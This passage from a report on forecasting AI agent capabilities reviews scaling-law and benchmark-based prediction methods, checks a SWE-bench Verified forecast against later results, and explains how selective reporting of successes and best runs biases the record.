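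Snell and colleagues doubt that fine-tuning on one task will work as well for agents, which have to combine many skills. They also don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up the learning of a new ability or brings out one the model already has. This matters to evaluators of dangerous capabilities because, if the model already has the ability, someone could bring it out with a little training, without waiting for a larger model.

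### Predicting agents from simpler tests

Because training models of many sizes is expensive, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used existing test results for 77 public models from 21 families in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They found that a single number, roughly a weighted average of a model's scores on common benchmarks, captured nearly 80% of the variation between models. Three such numbers, which roughly represented general ability, reasoning and programming, captured about 97%. They then used an S-shaped curve to relate these numbers to performance on a harder task.

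This method also predicts performance on a complex task from simpler abilities, but it uses data to estimate how much each ability matters instead of multiplying anything. For agents, programming skill had a large weight on both benchmarks the researchers studied.

Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to weaker models and tested them on stronger ones. They correctly predicted the rise in performance on four tasks from the original list of emergent abilities, mostly using models that scored only slightly above chance. Clearly weaker models also let them predict GPT-4's scores on two collections of agent tasks. The agent test is much less convincing than it sounds, because they held back only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one collection and only GPT-4 on the other.

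Their best evidence comes from testing their predictions on later models. They published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them in September against 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The predictions for the emergent tasks held up.

The method works only if the relationship between performance on simple tests and on harder tasks stays the same for new models. AISI's results suggest that it can change, because GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on separate skills but not on the long attack. A curve fitted to one developer's models could therefore give wrong forecasts for another's.

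### A forecast with a date

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted agents' benchmark scores for specific dates. Their main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether agents can fix real software faults. They first extended the trend in the leading models' Elo ratings, which are based on people's votes on which of two models answered better. They then used an S-shaped curve to convert the projected rating into a benchmark score.

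The researchers tried six versions of this approach on past results for 38 models. The version they chose had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from the release date. It was the second most accurate, behind a version based on a summary of several benchmarks, which lacked data for many leading models. Some of the tests covered only two months, so they provide little evidence of accuracy a year ahead.

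Pimpale and colleagues forecast that in January 2026 the best model would solve 54% of the problems with their own simple agent software and 87% with the best software anyone had built. The forecasts differ because the software greatly affects the score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with their simple software and 62.2% with the best public software.

*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, as the last milestone on SWE-bench Verified before the forecast date. Anthropic reported a score of 80.9% for that model, so the higher forecast was about six points too high. That is less than the method's typical error in the earlier tests. The researchers had worried that their forecasts would be too low, because their method ignored the new reasoning models, which use more computation to answer. The forecast of 54% applies only to the researchers'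 own software, so scores reported by developers can't be used to test it.

Both the forecast and the result partly reflect flaws in the benchmark, which makes comparing them less meaningful. The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes an audit OpenAI published in February 2026. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that failed all of those and solved everything else would score about 84%, less than the forecast of 87%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which can raise scores without any improvement in skill.

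The other forecasts were less precise. Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to match human experts on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. That interval fairly reflects their uncertainty, but it is so wide that it is of little use for planning.

All these forecasts concern the share of many tasks that a model solves, which is easier to predict than its result on a particular task. Pimpale and colleagues cite earlier work on BIG-Bench that could predict the average score across all its tests but not the scores on individual ones. Forecasting when agents will complete one specific attack or research project is therefore harder.

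### Why the record favours jumps

Researchers and journalists have more reason to write about a model that suddenly completes a task than about another year of partial scores. Suppose models can do half of the steps in each of 100 tasks, and a year later they can complete 20 of the tasks. If published reports cover all 20 completed tasks but only 8 of the other 80, someone who relied on the reports would conclude that partial success leads to completion within a year 71% of the time (20 of 28), when the true figure is 20%.

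The tests of forecasting methods have a similar bias. Snell and colleagues chose benchmarks on which larger models were already known to beat chance, and Ruan and colleagues chose tasks that others had already listed as emergent. These tests can show whether a method correctly predicts when a rise in performance will occur, but not how often it would predict a rise that never occurs. The experiment on induction showed that such false alarms are a real risk.

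In some cases, such as Tesla's work on self-driving and the reliability of newer agents on GAIA, partial success took years to become reliable or has not yet done so. These examples don't establish how common such delays are, because nobody has collected these cases systematically either.

Reporting the best run creates another bias. If a model completes the task in 10% of its runs, a set of ten runs will include at least one complete run about 65% of the time. A chart that shows only the best run doesn't show that the model usually fails. AISI's charts include some best attempts, but its reports also give averages and the number of complete runs.

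A single impressive result can also make one model seem further ahead than it is. After the results for Mythos Preview were announced, sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on several benchmarks. Epoch AI then compiled all the public evidence on Mythos Preview's security skills instead of relying on the announcement.

A less biased record would start with tasks chosen before anyone knew which models would complete. Researchers would retest every task at regular intervals and publish all the results, including failures. They would also have to treat unfinished tasks as still open, since a task that no model has completed after two years might be completed in the third. AISI did part of this when it published partial scores for both of its attacks before any model had completed either, but two tasks are far too few to estimate how often partial success leads to completion.
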